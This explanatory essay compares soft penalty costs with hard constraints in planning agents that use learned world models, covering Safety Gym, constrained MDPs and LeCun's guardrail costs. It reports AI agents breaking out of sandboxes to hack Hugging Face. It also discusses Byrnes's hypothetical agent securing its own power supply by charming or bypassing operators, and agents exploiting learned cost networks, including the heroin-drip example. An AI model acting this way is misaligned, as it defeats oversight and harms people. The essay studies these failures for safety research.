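# Hard constraints and soft penalty costs in agents that plan with a learned world model

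## What is a planning agent with a learned model, and what counts as a limit?

An agent that plans with a learned world model uses the model to predict where many possible courses of action would lead, then picks the one with the best predicted result. The model is a neural network, trained on recorded experience, that predicts what will follow from a given situation and action. Such agents steer robots and play board games. They belong to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical feedback. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of that field concerned with avoiding harm in the process.

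A designer can give such an agent a limit in two basic ways. A soft penalty lowers the score of any plan that breaks the limit, but the agent may still choose that plan if it scores well enough elsewhere. A hard constraint rules out every plan that breaks the limit, whatever its score. The two are difficult to compare because people often don't specify what the limit applies to. Keeping the average number of accidents low over many runs is a much weaker requirement than having no accidents at all, and the literature has used "hard" for both.

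### A robot, a goal and some hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. In one task, a small wheeled robot called Car has to reach a goal on a flat floor. Each of its two main wheels has its own motor and a third wheel rolls freely, so even driving straight requires coordinating the two motors. Circles on the floor mark hazards, which the robot can drive across without being slowed down.

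The simulator gives a reward for getting closer to the goal and a bonus for arriving, then moves the goal somewhere else. It also outputs a separate cost, which is 1 for each step the robot spends inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The layout changes at the start of each episode, so memorising a route doesn't help.

Designers keep reward and cost separate because combining them into one score means guessing in advance how much weight to give the cost. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula gives the right weight for a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to cut through hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that a separate cost will transfer better between tasks. A rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot's job is, while a reward for assembling one product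 is of little use for teaching a robot to assemble another.

### One turn of the planning loop

Suppose the robot has a trained world model, and a hazard lies between it and the goal. Each decision then goes as follows.

1. The robot observes. Its sensors report its own motion and the proximity of the goal and the hazards in each direction.
2. An encoder, itself a neural network, compresses the observation (and often some earlier ones) into a list of numbers called the latent state.
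3. The planner proposes many candidate action sequences. For each one the world model predicts the next latent state, takes that prediction as its new starting point, and carries on to the end of the sequence.
4. The planner scores the imagined futures. Say one candidate cuts across the hazard and gains 0.9 in reward, with three predicted steps inside, while another goes around and gains only 0.6, with none.
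5. The robot carries out the first action of the winning sequence and throws the rest away.
6. It observes again and plans again.

Engineers call this model predictive control (MPC). The agent discards most of each plan because its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they run, and a new observation lets it correct them.

The planner in *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (Chahe, Cai and Zhou, 2026) samples 128 candidate sequences of six steps, keeps the four best, and samples a new batch around those four. Over six rounds it predicts 768 futures to choose one small movement. This search procedure, the cross-entropy method, is common in the literature on planning with world models. The planner scores each candidate by the distance between the predicted final latent state and the latent state of a photograph taken at the goal. The score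 has no term for obstacles, so any protection against collisions has to come from elsewhere in the robot.

Two weaknesses in the planning loop affect any limit a designer adds to it. First, the latent state is a learned summary, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. Second, the planning horizon is short. A six-step plan covers only hazards within six steps' travel, so a robot may drive into a pocket that it cannot leave without crossing a hazard. A common remedy is an extra network, called a value function or critic, that estimates the reward or cost still to come after the plan ends.

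### Planning on the spot and training in advance

A world model can also be used before the robot is deployed, to train a policy, a network that maps observations directly to actions. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents an online and a background version of one agent. The online version runs the loop above at every decision. The background version starts from stored observations, imagines rollouts 15 steps long, and uses the predicted rewards and costs to train a policy. *SafeDreamer* includes the background version because online planning takes too long for some real-time uses. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to larger robot models, training them inside a video world model that also predicts the risk of collision.

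A planner that searches at decision time produces a plan and a predicted cost, which a designer can check before the robot moves. If the designer tightens the limit, the planner can apply the new limit at its next decision. A trained policy produces no plan to check, and changing its limit usually requires more training. Even if the policy no longer uses the world model, it can keep biases it learned from imagined experience, as Wang and colleagues observe.

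### The constrained Markov decision process

Most of the field states its problems in one mathematical form, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward r, a cost c and a cost limit d. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The task is to find a policy π that solves

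maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, given randomness in the starting layout, the robot's motion and the policy's own choices. An agent with several kinds of cost has a separate limit for each. The planning loop also counts as a policy, since it turns observations into actions.

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. When it is below 1, later events count for less, which keeps long sums finite and steadies learning. But it also makes the same unsafe behavior count less toward a safety limit if it happens later. With γ = 0.99, a robot that spends its first 25 steps inside a hazard accumulates a discounted cost of about 22. If it spends 25 steps there starting at step 300, the discounted cost is about 1.1. Ray and colleagues avoid this by defining the problem without discounting, with d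 = 25. However, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) report in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the standard implementations they tested train their value estimates on discounted sums, while the evaluation uses undiscounted totals.

### What the limit can apply to

The CMDP formula limits expected total cost, which is one of several ways to define a constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common formulations. For the wheeled robot, these reduce to a few different requirements.

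A limit of d = 25 on expected total cost lets the robot spend an average of up to 25 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards, but it doesn't limit the number in any single episode.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation. For example, it might require that the robot enter a hazard in no more than 5% of episodes. An episode counts as one violation whether the robot spends one step in a hazard or five hundred.

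A per-step limit applies to each step separately, and it can restrict either the average cost at that step or the actual cost. It suits quantities that vary by degree. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives examples such as the torque in a robot's joints, the voltage in a power grid and the distance to an obstacle. The limit can change over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

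The strictest requirement is that no violation ever happens, meaning that the probability of cₜ exceeding 0 at any step is zero. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, uses this requirement for a simulated robot much like Car and ends the episode at the first step inside a hazard. The requirement only makes sense if some policy can meet it from every starting position, which Younger explicitly assumes.

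Four invented policies show how far apart these demands are.

| Policy | Steps inside hazards | Mean cost | Episodes with a violation | Mean cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-cutter | 25 in every episode | 25 | 100% | 25 |
| Occasional trespasser | 100 in one episode out of 4, otherwise 0 | 25 | 25% | 100 |
| Rarely stuck | 1,000 in one episode out of 40, otherwise 0 | 25 | 2.5% | 250 |
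| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The top three policies all satisfy an expected-cost limit of 25 but fail a limit of zero violations. Under a 5% chance constraint, the corner-cutter and the occasional trespasser fail, but the policy that occasionally sits in a hazard for a whole episode passes. Under a budget of 25 for every episode, the corner-cutter passes and the policy that gets stuck fails. These last two limits can't be ranked by strictness, because each allows a policy that the other rules out. The parked robot satisfies every limit but never reaches a goal, so safety figures mean little without the reward beside them.

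Trained policies show the same gap between the average and the worst episodes. On a Safety-Gymnasium task with a simpler robot, Tetteh and Fleming measured policies with a mean cost of 19, within the limit of 25, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139.

A mean is also hard to measure when the damage is rare. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that expected cost is an average over infinitely many runs, which experimenters can only estimate from finitely many. For the policy that gets stuck in one episode out of 40, a test of 20 episodes has about a 60% chance of containing no bad episodes, in which case the tester would record a mean cost of zero. With 100 episodes, the chance is still about 8%.

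Some of these limits imply others. The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, so an expected-cost limit of 0.05, without discounting, guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation. With a limit of 25, the inequality gives no information, since no probability exceeds 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on this kind of implication and notes that the converse does not hold. In the table, for example, the policy that gets stuck meets a 5% chance constraint even though its expected cost is 500 times the 0.05 limit.

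When d = 0, a limit on the average cost is equivalent to a limit on the cost of each episode. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if a violation has probability zero. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this fact to express a ban on violations as an ordinary CMDP. They accept positive limits for things like battery use or wear, where a little is tolerable, but reject the customary limit of 25 for catastrophic failures because they consider any catastrophe unacceptable.

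A limit can also be a budget that the agent must never exceed at any moment, which is stricter than a limit on the average but looser than an absolute ban. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to a car's fuel, because a car can run only on the fuel in its tank, whatever the expected amount. They prove that a policy which is optimal under an expected-cost limit or a chance constraint can exceed such a budget by any amount. They also prove that a good policy has to take into account how much of the budget has been used. For example, a robot that has used 24 of its 25 steps should behave differently from one in the same place that has used none, but a policy based only on the robot's surroundings would treat them the same. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, because the problem includes the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items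 under a weight limit.

### Two meanings of "hard"

In one sense, "hard" describes the form of a rule. Of the two candidate plans, one crosses the hazard (reward 0.9, three steps inside) and the other goes around it (reward 0.6). With a penalty of 0.05 per step inside, the shortcut scores 0.75 and wins, but with a penalty of 0.2 it scores 0.3 and loses. If the shortcut's reward were 5, it would win under either penalty. Under a hard constraint, a plan with three predicted steps inside the hazard is ineligible whatever its reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) makes the same distinction, placing soft constraints in the objective function and hard ones in the feasible set, which is the set of solutions that remain eligible.

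In the other sense, "hard" describes an outcome, meaning that no violation happens in the world. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses the word this way. Its top level of safety guarantees that the system satisfies its constraints at all times, the middle level guarantees this with some probability, and the bottom level only encourages it. Penalties and limits on expected total cost both belong to the bottom level.

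A CMDP with d = 25 is therefore hard by one usage, because a policy that averages 26 is ineligible no matter how much reward it earns, and soft by the other, because an eligible policy may still cross a hazard in every episode. Neither usage is wrong, but switching between them in an argument quickly leads to mistakes. It seems clearest to use "hard constraint" for the form of the rule and to say "no violations" when that is the claim.

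The gap between a rule's form and its outcome is widest for an agent that plans with a learned model, because the rule applies to predictions. Younger's planner imposes its safety condition at every step of every plan, but Younger states that this enforces safety in the learned model, not in the environment. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose internal state no longer includes an obstacle hidden from view, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. Similarly, if a hazard were missing from the Car robot's latent state, the predicted cost would be 0, the plan would satisfy the hard constraint, and the robot would drive into the hazard. Conversely, a robot under a well-chosen soft penalty might go thousands of episodes without a violation, although the penalty doesn't forbid one.

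### Where a limit can act

The same limit on hazard steps can enter the system at four points, and a designer may use more than one.

Limits are most commonly placed in the objective. The planner, or the algorithm that trains the policy, subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, so a plan that breaks a limit scores lower but is not ruled out. Yann LeCun's "guardrail costs", safety terms that a planner minimises together with its task cost, are an example. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the main advantage of soft constraints is that they need no explicit model of the environment, since the agent learns about safety through experience. The drawback is that the agent can try any action while it learns.

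A designer can instead restrict the set of allowed plans. Constrained planners, such as the online version of SafeDreamer, predict the cost of each candidate plan and discard those over the limit before comparing rewards. This requires a world model that predicts cost as well as motion. The planner also needs a rule for when no candidate is within the limit. SafeDreamer prefers the candidates with the lowest predicted cost whenever too few are within it.

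A limit in the training update governs how the policy network changes. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) looks for small changes that should keep expected cost within d, while Lagrangian methods raise or lower the weight on cost during training. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) contrasts such limits, which apply across all of training, with the validation of a single plan. The update does not check the robot's actions after training ends.

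Finally, a safety layer can limit the final action. It takes the action the planner or policy proposes and, if it looks unsafe, replaces it with the nearest one that should be safe. On the robot that Chahe and colleagues drove through real buildings, the world model proposed waypoints from camera images, and a separate, conventional navigation system with its own laser scanner handled the obstacles. When a waypoint was out of reach, the navigation system tried points at 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the distance before abandoning the waypoint.

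*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends combining soft penalties during training, when mistakes in simulation do little harm, with a hard filter on the deployed robot's actions. How much protection the filter adds depends on its source of information. A filter that uses a laser scanner can detect a wall that the world model has missed, but one that relies on the same world model as the planner will tend to miss it too.

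## What are guardrail costs, and can they be written correctly?

The term "guardrail cost" comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed an agent that plans with a learned world model and picks the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Some costs measure progress on the task, and others, the guardrails, measure danger. LeCun argues that such an agent would be controllable and safe because of how it is built. That claim depends on how the guardrails enter the planner's calculation and on whether anyone can write them correctly.

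### What the planner minimises

LeCun's agent runs the usual planning loop, and a cost module scores the latent states that the world model predicts. The score is a single number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort, so lower is better.

The cost module has two parts. Designers fix the first, the intrinsic cost, before training, and it does not change afterward. LeCun's examples of what it penalizes in a robot include force overloads, dangerous heat or chemicals, and a low battery. The intrinsic cost can also include drives, such as curiosity or, in a legged robot, a drive to stand up. The second part, the critic, is a network that estimates future intrinsic cost. It learns from pairs in the agent's memory, each made up of an earlier state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time later. Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's estimate and that later cost.

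Each part is a weighted sum:

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Here s is a latent state, each ICᵢ is an intrinsic cost, each TCⱼ is a trained critic, and uᵢ and vⱼ are weights. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights for the current task. The planner adds up C(s) over the predicted states and searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total.

LeCun later gave guardrails a place of their own. In the slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he separates a task cost, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, from guardrail costs, which apply to every state along the way. Combining that layout with the weighted sum from the 2022 paper gives the planner's problem:

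minimise over a₀, a₁, a₂, …   C_task(final state) + Σₜ Σᵢ uᵢ Gᵢ(sₜ),   with sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

Pred is the world model, and each Gᵢ is one guardrail cost.

Suppose the wheeled robot has a hazard between it and the goal, and the task cost is the fraction of the journey remaining, which is 0.1 after the shortcut and 0.4 after the detour. The only guardrail is a cost of 1 for each predicted step inside a hazard, and the shortcut has three such steps. With weight u, the shortcut costs 0.1 + 3u and the detour costs 0.4, so the planner takes the detour if u is above 0.1 and the shortcut if u is below 0.1. If the guardrail applied only to the final state, the shortcut would cost 0.1 whatever the weight, because the robot would have left the hazard by then.

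### Guardrails are terms in a sum

LeCun makes guardrails part of the objective. His 2024 slides define them as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety", and the agent chooses the actions that minimise the objectives. This procedure has no step that rejects a plan for breaking a guardrail. Meta AI's earlier summary of his ideas, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), lists "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints", along with damage to the agent, among the things the intrinsic cost counts as discomfort. Guardrail costs are therefore soft penalties, which make a plan worse without ruling it out.

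Some of the confusion may come from LeCun's broad use of "constraint satisfaction", which the 2022 paper treats as roughly interchangeable with energy minimisation. He is right in the sense that a hard constraint is equivalent to a cost of zero inside the limit and infinity outside it. But LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the planner can follow the slope of the cost towards better actions, and a jump to infinity has no slope to follow. He does allow for search methods that don't need slopes, such as tree search, so the architecture could include a true constraint. The formula he gives, though, is an ordinary weighted sum, and whether a finite weight can enforce a limit as a hard constraint does depends on conditions that the next section sets out.

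A few of LeCun's examples would make poor hard constraints. He suggests that energy should be high when a robot is "wielding dangerous tools", but a kitchen robot has to hold a knife to chop an onion. If the penalty for holding the knife is added to the other costs, the value of the meal can outweigh it, whereas a hard constraint would forbid holding the knife at all. A designer who wanted a hard rule would need a more precise function, perhaps of the blade's speed and its distance from a person, which would be much harder to write.

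LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost should be immutable, because if learning or outside interference could alter it, the agent could drift towards bad behaviour. But the configurator sets the weights, and a guardrail with a weight of zero does nothing, even if its formula never changes. LeCun recognises part of this risk, warning that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make an agent's basic drives hard to control, including "cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He suggests allowing only simple reweighting, which stops the configurator from rewriting a guardrail but still lets it lower the guardrail's weight. To make a guardrail immutable in effect, the designer would also have to fix its weight, or at least set a minimum.

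### What "safe by design" covers

LeCun writes in his slides that future systems should be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", unlike large language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. He reasons that if each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 tokens, that is about 37%. He concludes that such models are not controllable.

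The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Neither assumption has held up well. A long proof is invalid if even one error goes uncorrected, yet LeCun himself said in October 2026 that AI can prove mathematical theorems, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's behaviour on examples, and developers have to hope that the change carries over to new situations. In LeCun's design, engineers can read the guardrail and change it directly, without retraining the agent. This makes the agent easier to control, but several parts of the design limit that advantage.

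Guardrails don't check everything the agent does, because it doesn't always plan. Planning occupies the agent's only world model, so LeCun adds a faster mode in which a policy trained to imitate the planner's choices acts directly, without guardrail checks. As with a fine-tuned language model, the worry is that the policy's trained behavior may not hold up in unfamiliar situations.

Another problem is that harm beyond the planning horizon enters the total cost only through the critic, a trained network that can be wrong. The agent's long-range caution depends on that network even if designers make the guardrail permanent.

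The planner also faces uncertainty about what will happen within the horizon. LeCun's world model can predict several possible futures, and his slides allow planning for either the average case or the worst case. Suppose that in one of ten equally likely futures a person steps in front of the robot, at a guardrail cost of 5, and that waiting would add 1 to the task cost. The average guardrail cost is 0.5, so a planner that uses averages drives on, while a planner with the same guardrail that uses the worst case waits.

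LeCun also wants agents to plan at several levels of detail, with guardrails at each. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top-level plan involves airports, and a lower-level plan involves hailing a taxi. A guardrail that protects pedestrians can work only at a level where the latent state still represents pedestrians. This is a particular concern for LeCun's preferred kind of world model, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), because its encoder can drop details that are hard to predict, which often include what a pedestrian will do next.

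### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes the company as a builder of world models that raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round. LeCun's account of planning has changed little. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he again describes specifying a target state and using optimisation to find actions that reach it.

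At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun asked how anyone could make sure that a system acts safely if it can't predict the consequences of its own actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). This seems a sound argument for world models, since a planner can't avoid a danger it doesn't foresee. But safety requires more than foresight. The wheeled robot may predict that the shortcut crosses a hazard and still take it, because the hazard penalty has a weight of only 0.05.

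Journalists also asked LeCun about a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. In the best known, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview published on 1 October, quotes him calling the incidents "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". 金融界 reports that he made the same case more generally in Seoul, saying that the incidents mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards and that better system architecture and safety engineering could control the risk.

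This is a reasonable diagnosis of the sandboxes, but it doesn't fit guardrail costs well. A sandbox is meant to make breaking out impossible, so it is closer to a hard constraint on actions than to a penalty added to the objective. If the agents really did what they had been asked, the request left out something that the people making it cared about. A better sandbox would have contained the results of that omission, while a guardrail cost would have helped only if someone had thought of the missing term beforehand.

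LeCun was also more optimistic about fine-tuning in Seoul than in his 2024 slides. He said developers can fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that such models are uncontrollable without a major redesign, unless he means only that fine-tuning is good enough for today's systems because he thinks they are so limited.

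### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), Steven Byrnes, who researches the motivations of brain-like AI, grants that LeCun's architecture might lead to AI that is kind and controllable. But he argues that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost module to get that result. He thinks this is the hardest part, and says that LeCun's paper offers only a few phrases on it.

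Byrnes starts with hunger, pain and curiosity, three of the drives that LeCun lists. If hunger means a low battery, an agent that can work out that people might decline to recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply. It might do so by charming its operators or by finding a way to recharge without permission. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons, because people might hurt it or fail to provide anything interesting. This is an example of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as resources, staying switched on and freedom from interference, are useful for very different goals.

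Byrnes thinks deleting the three drives wouldn't solve the problem. Curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn, and a wish to design a better solar cell leads to the same problem. Treating the agent well wouldn't be enough either. People often respond to good treatment with kindness, but they already have social motives, and Byrnes points out that sociopaths feel hunger and pain too.

LeCun proposes giving the agent social motives through the intrinsic cost, which could make it pleasant for the agent to be around people and see them happy, and unpleasant to see them in pain. Byrnes replies that the agent would be torn between these motives and its other drives, and that nothing in the design ensures that the social motives win. Soft penalties generally have this weakness, because other costs can outweigh them.

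A hard constraint would address that complaint, but Byrnes's next one applies to constraints too. He asks how anyone would write the social terms. LeCun doesn't say, so Byrnes works out a plausible version. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether a nearby human is experiencing joy and whether one is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings into a weighted average and train a network to predict it for any frame. They then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

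The agent could strap people into beds and keep them on a heroin drip until, delirious, they thank it for the drug. Joy, company and praise could all score 10, and pain could score 0. Byrnes argues that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to think an agent wouldn't do this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would. A hard constraint requiring a score of at least 9 would allow this plan, just as a penalty would.

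According to Byrnes, the underlying difficulty is that two networks must produce sensible outputs far outside their training data. The frozen scoring network has seen only the frames that people rated, and the critic has to judge plans unlike anything the agent has tried. This is worse than ordinary prediction error because the planner searches for low costs, so it tends to find the cases where a network's output is too low. In one of his examples, an agent that enjoys films of happy people starts making its own and discovers that certain odd visual textures produce extremely high scores, although they have nothing to do with happiness.

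LeCun recommends freezing the network to protect against drift, but this also preserves its mistakes. The intrinsic cost takes a learned latent state as its input, so a guardrail about anything more abstract than a sensor reading will probably need a trained component to recognise it, and that component would be "immutable" only in the sense that its training has stopped.

LeCun's position has to be pieced together from his 2022 paper and interviews. In the paper he argues that designing an objective is considerably simpler than programming a complete behaviour, and more robust, since an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change. 박 reports that in Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that AI improves gradually and in many separate areas, so a superhuman system won't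 suddenly appear. On that view, engineers will find and correct bad guardrails while the agents are still weak.

Byrnes and LeCun therefore disagree largely about whether repeated corrections will eventually make guardrails reliable. Byrnes expects that they won't, because removing one strange plan that fools a network leaves countless others, and researchers have no general method for making networks robust to inputs chosen to fool them. LeCun's comparison with jets is strongest where people can measure what they want. Engineers know what it means for a turbine blade to break, and they can test blades until they stop breaking. They can test a limit on the force of a robot arm in the same way, because force is measurable. The comparison is weaker for a guardrail against making people worse off, because the heroin plan passes the test that the guardrail's designers wrote.

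A weakness in Byrnes's case is that he had to invent the scoring network he criticises. He acknowledges this and invites LeCun to correct him. His more alarming examples also require an agent that can reason about its operators and act on a large scale. A wheeled robot avoiding circles on a floor can't do either, and the simulator calculates that robot's cost exactly.

### Do constraints only move the problem?

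Critics of constrained reinforcement learning similarly argue that if nobody can write a correct reward, asking for a correct constraint instead doesn't help, because writing the constraint poses the same difficulty.

A soft penalty needs a cost and a weight, and a hard constraint needs a cost and a limit, so the critics are right that both fail if the cost misses the harm. But a limit, such as 25 steps in a hazard, is in units that an engineer can discuss with a customer or a regulator. A weight of 0.1 can't be interpreted without knowing how much reward is at stake, and its effect changes whenever the reward does. Using a constraint therefore removes the need to guess the weight, which is easier to remove than the need to guess the cost.

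Ray and colleagues argue that "don'ts" are easier to learn than complete objectives and carry over better between tasks. If so, it is worthwhile to shift the problem from writing a correct objective to writing correct guardrail costs.

If the guardrail cost is separate from the reward, a safety team can test one cost function thoroughly and use it in many products, whereas a combined score would need testing again for each. Separate records of reward and cost also help explain failures. If a robot drives through hazards, they show whether the cost failed to register the hazards or registered them but was outweighed by the reward.

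But none of these benefits requires a hard constraint. LeCun's guardrails are separate from the task cost until the planner adds them together, so they can carry over between tasks too. Separating safety from the task and making it non-negotiable are independent decisions.

Some prohibitions don't transfer well between tasks. A ban on dangerous tools such as knives suits a delivery robot but keeps a kitchen robot from doing its job. Prohibitions transfer best when they name the harm itself, such as injuring someone, and worst when they name something that often accompanies it. Unfortunately, the things that accompany harm are usually easier to detect than the harm itself.

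### Learning the cost from human judgements

When nobody can write the cost, a network can learn it from people's judgements of examples. This case matters most for the claim that "don'ts" are easier to learn, and the mathematics only partly supports that claim.

The standard approach shows a person two recordings, A and B, and asks which is worse. A common model of the answers is

P(A judged worse than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Ĉ(A) − Ĉ(B))))

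where Ĉ is the learned cost of a whole recording. If A costs 2 and B costs 1, the model predicts that people will pick A as the worse one about 73% of the time. Training adjusts Ĉ until its predictions match the answers people actually gave.

The formula uses only the difference between the two costs, so adding 10 to the cost of every recording leaves every prediction unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't establish where zero is. This doesn't matter for a soft penalty, because every plan loses the same extra amount and the ranking stays the same. But a hard constraint that Ĉ must not exceed 25 would allow a plan with a learned cost of 20, then exclude the same plan after the shift raised its cost to 30. For a hard constraint, the people judging therefore have to say whether individual recordings are acceptable, as well as which of two is worse, although they may find the yes-or-no question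 easier to answer consistently.

Reasons can also help a network identify what caused the harm. Suppose that in every recording people condemned, the robot was inside a hazard, moving fast and close to a wall. A network trained on the verdicts alone could attribute the harm to any of the three. If it picks speed, the learned cost won't penalize a slow robot for staying in a hazard. A person who adds "because it drove into the circle" rules out the other two explanations, provided the training method can use the comment. This matters for transfer because a new task is likely to separate features that happened to occur together in the old one. But a person's reasons are only as good as their understanding, and people can't mention dangers they never noticed.

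Training a network to recognize violations is also hard because there are few examples. If one recording in 1,000 shows a violation, 5,000 randomly chosen recordings contain about five. A network that labeled every recording "safe" would be 99.9% accurate but useless as a guardrail. Researchers can deliberately collect more violations in a simulator, but a cost learned from simulated harm must then also work for real harm.

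A learned cost that is nearly always right may still protect poorly, because of the search that Byrnes describes. Suppose a planner considers 768 possible futures, 500 of which pass through a hazard, and each of those 500 has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly given zero cost. The chance that at least one is wrongly scored is over 99%. If plans through the hazard earn more reward than plans around it, the planner will then choose one of the wrongly scored plans. A hard constraint won't prevent this, because the plan appears to satisfy it, and a large penalty weight won't help, because the cost it multiplies is zero.

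So Ray and colleagues' answer seems right for prohibitions that a sensor can check, and for harms that people easily recognise and that happen often enough to provide examples. It is much weaker for the broad guardrails that LeCun's more ambitious agents would need, because a rule may still apply in a new task where the network trained to recognise violations fails.

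## When does a penalty give the same behaviour as a constraint?

Even with a cost function that captures the harm exactly and a world model that never errs, a designer has to choose between putting a weight on the cost and setting a limit on it. A heavy enough weight gives the same behaviour as a limit in some problems, but in others no weight does. An example with only three plans is enough to show why.

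### Three plans and a limit of 3

| Plan | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 6 |
| Compromise | 6 | 3 |
| Detour | 4 | 0 |

Under a hard constraint with a cost limit of 3, the planner discards the shortcut and picks the compromise, because 6 beats 4.

With a soft penalty in place of the limit, each plan scores its reward minus w times its cost. The compromise beats the shortcut only if 6 − 3w is greater than 10 − 6w, which requires w above 4/3. It beats the detour only if 6 − 3w is greater than 4, which requires w below 2/3. No weight meets both conditions, so the planner never picks the compromise. It picks the shortcut when w is below 1 and the detour when w is above 1. At w = 1, those two plans tie at 4 points and the compromise scores 3.

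A graph with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis shows why. Plans with equal scores lie on a straight line of slope w, and the planner picks the plan on the highest such line. The line joining the detour to the shortcut passes through a reward of 7 at a cost of 3. The compromise earns only 6 at that cost, so it lies below the line, and either the detour or the shortcut scores higher for any w. If the compromise earned 8, it would lie above the line, and the planner would pick it for any w between 2/3 and 4/3.

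Choosing between the shortcut and the detour by coin toss gives a mean reward of 7 and a mean cost of 3. If the limit applies to expected cost and the planner may randomise, the coin toss is the best option within the limit, so the planner rejects the compromise under the constraint too. But half of the runs would cost 6, twice the limit. A designer who needs every run to stay within 3 wants the compromise, and no penalty weight will make the planner choose it.

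### A policy that has to randomise

Random choices fill in the gaps between plans, but they create a different problem for fixed weights. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári gives a two-state example in his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. An agent starts in a left state or a right state, and only its first step counts. On the left it can stay, which earns nothing, or go right, which earns a reward of 1 and a second score of −1. On the right it can only stay, which earns 1 on both counts. The agent has to maximise its expected reward while keeping the expected second score at zero or above. (The second score is a cost with its sign reversed.)

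Say the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, and let q be the probability that it then goes right.

expected reward = 0.2 + 0.8q

expected second score = 0.2 − 0.8q

The second score is at least zero only if q, the probability of going right, is at most 0.25. The reward grows with q, so the best policy that meets this constraint goes right exactly a quarter of the time and earns 0.4. Always staying also meets the constraint but earns 0.2. Always going right earns 1 but lowers the second score to −0.6.

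If we add the two with a weight w, no value of w makes the agent prefer to go right a quarter of the time. The total is 0.2(1 + w) + 0.8q(1 − w). If w is below 1, the total rises with q, so the agent always goes right. If w is above 1, the total falls with q, so the agent never goes right. If w is exactly 1, the total doesn't depend on q, and the agent is indifferent between all policies, including those that break the limit.

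The right value of q also depends on where episodes start. If the agent starts on the left only 60% of the time, q rises to two thirds, because more episodes start on the right and earn credit that the agent can use on the left. With an ordinary reward function, the best behaviour on the left never depends on how often the agent starts elsewhere, because some policy is best from every starting state.

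A designer may want to avoid randomising because, as Szepesvári points out, random decisions are hard to explain, to reproduce or to hold anyone accountable for. But here a ban on randomising would halve the reward, from 0.4 to 0.2. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

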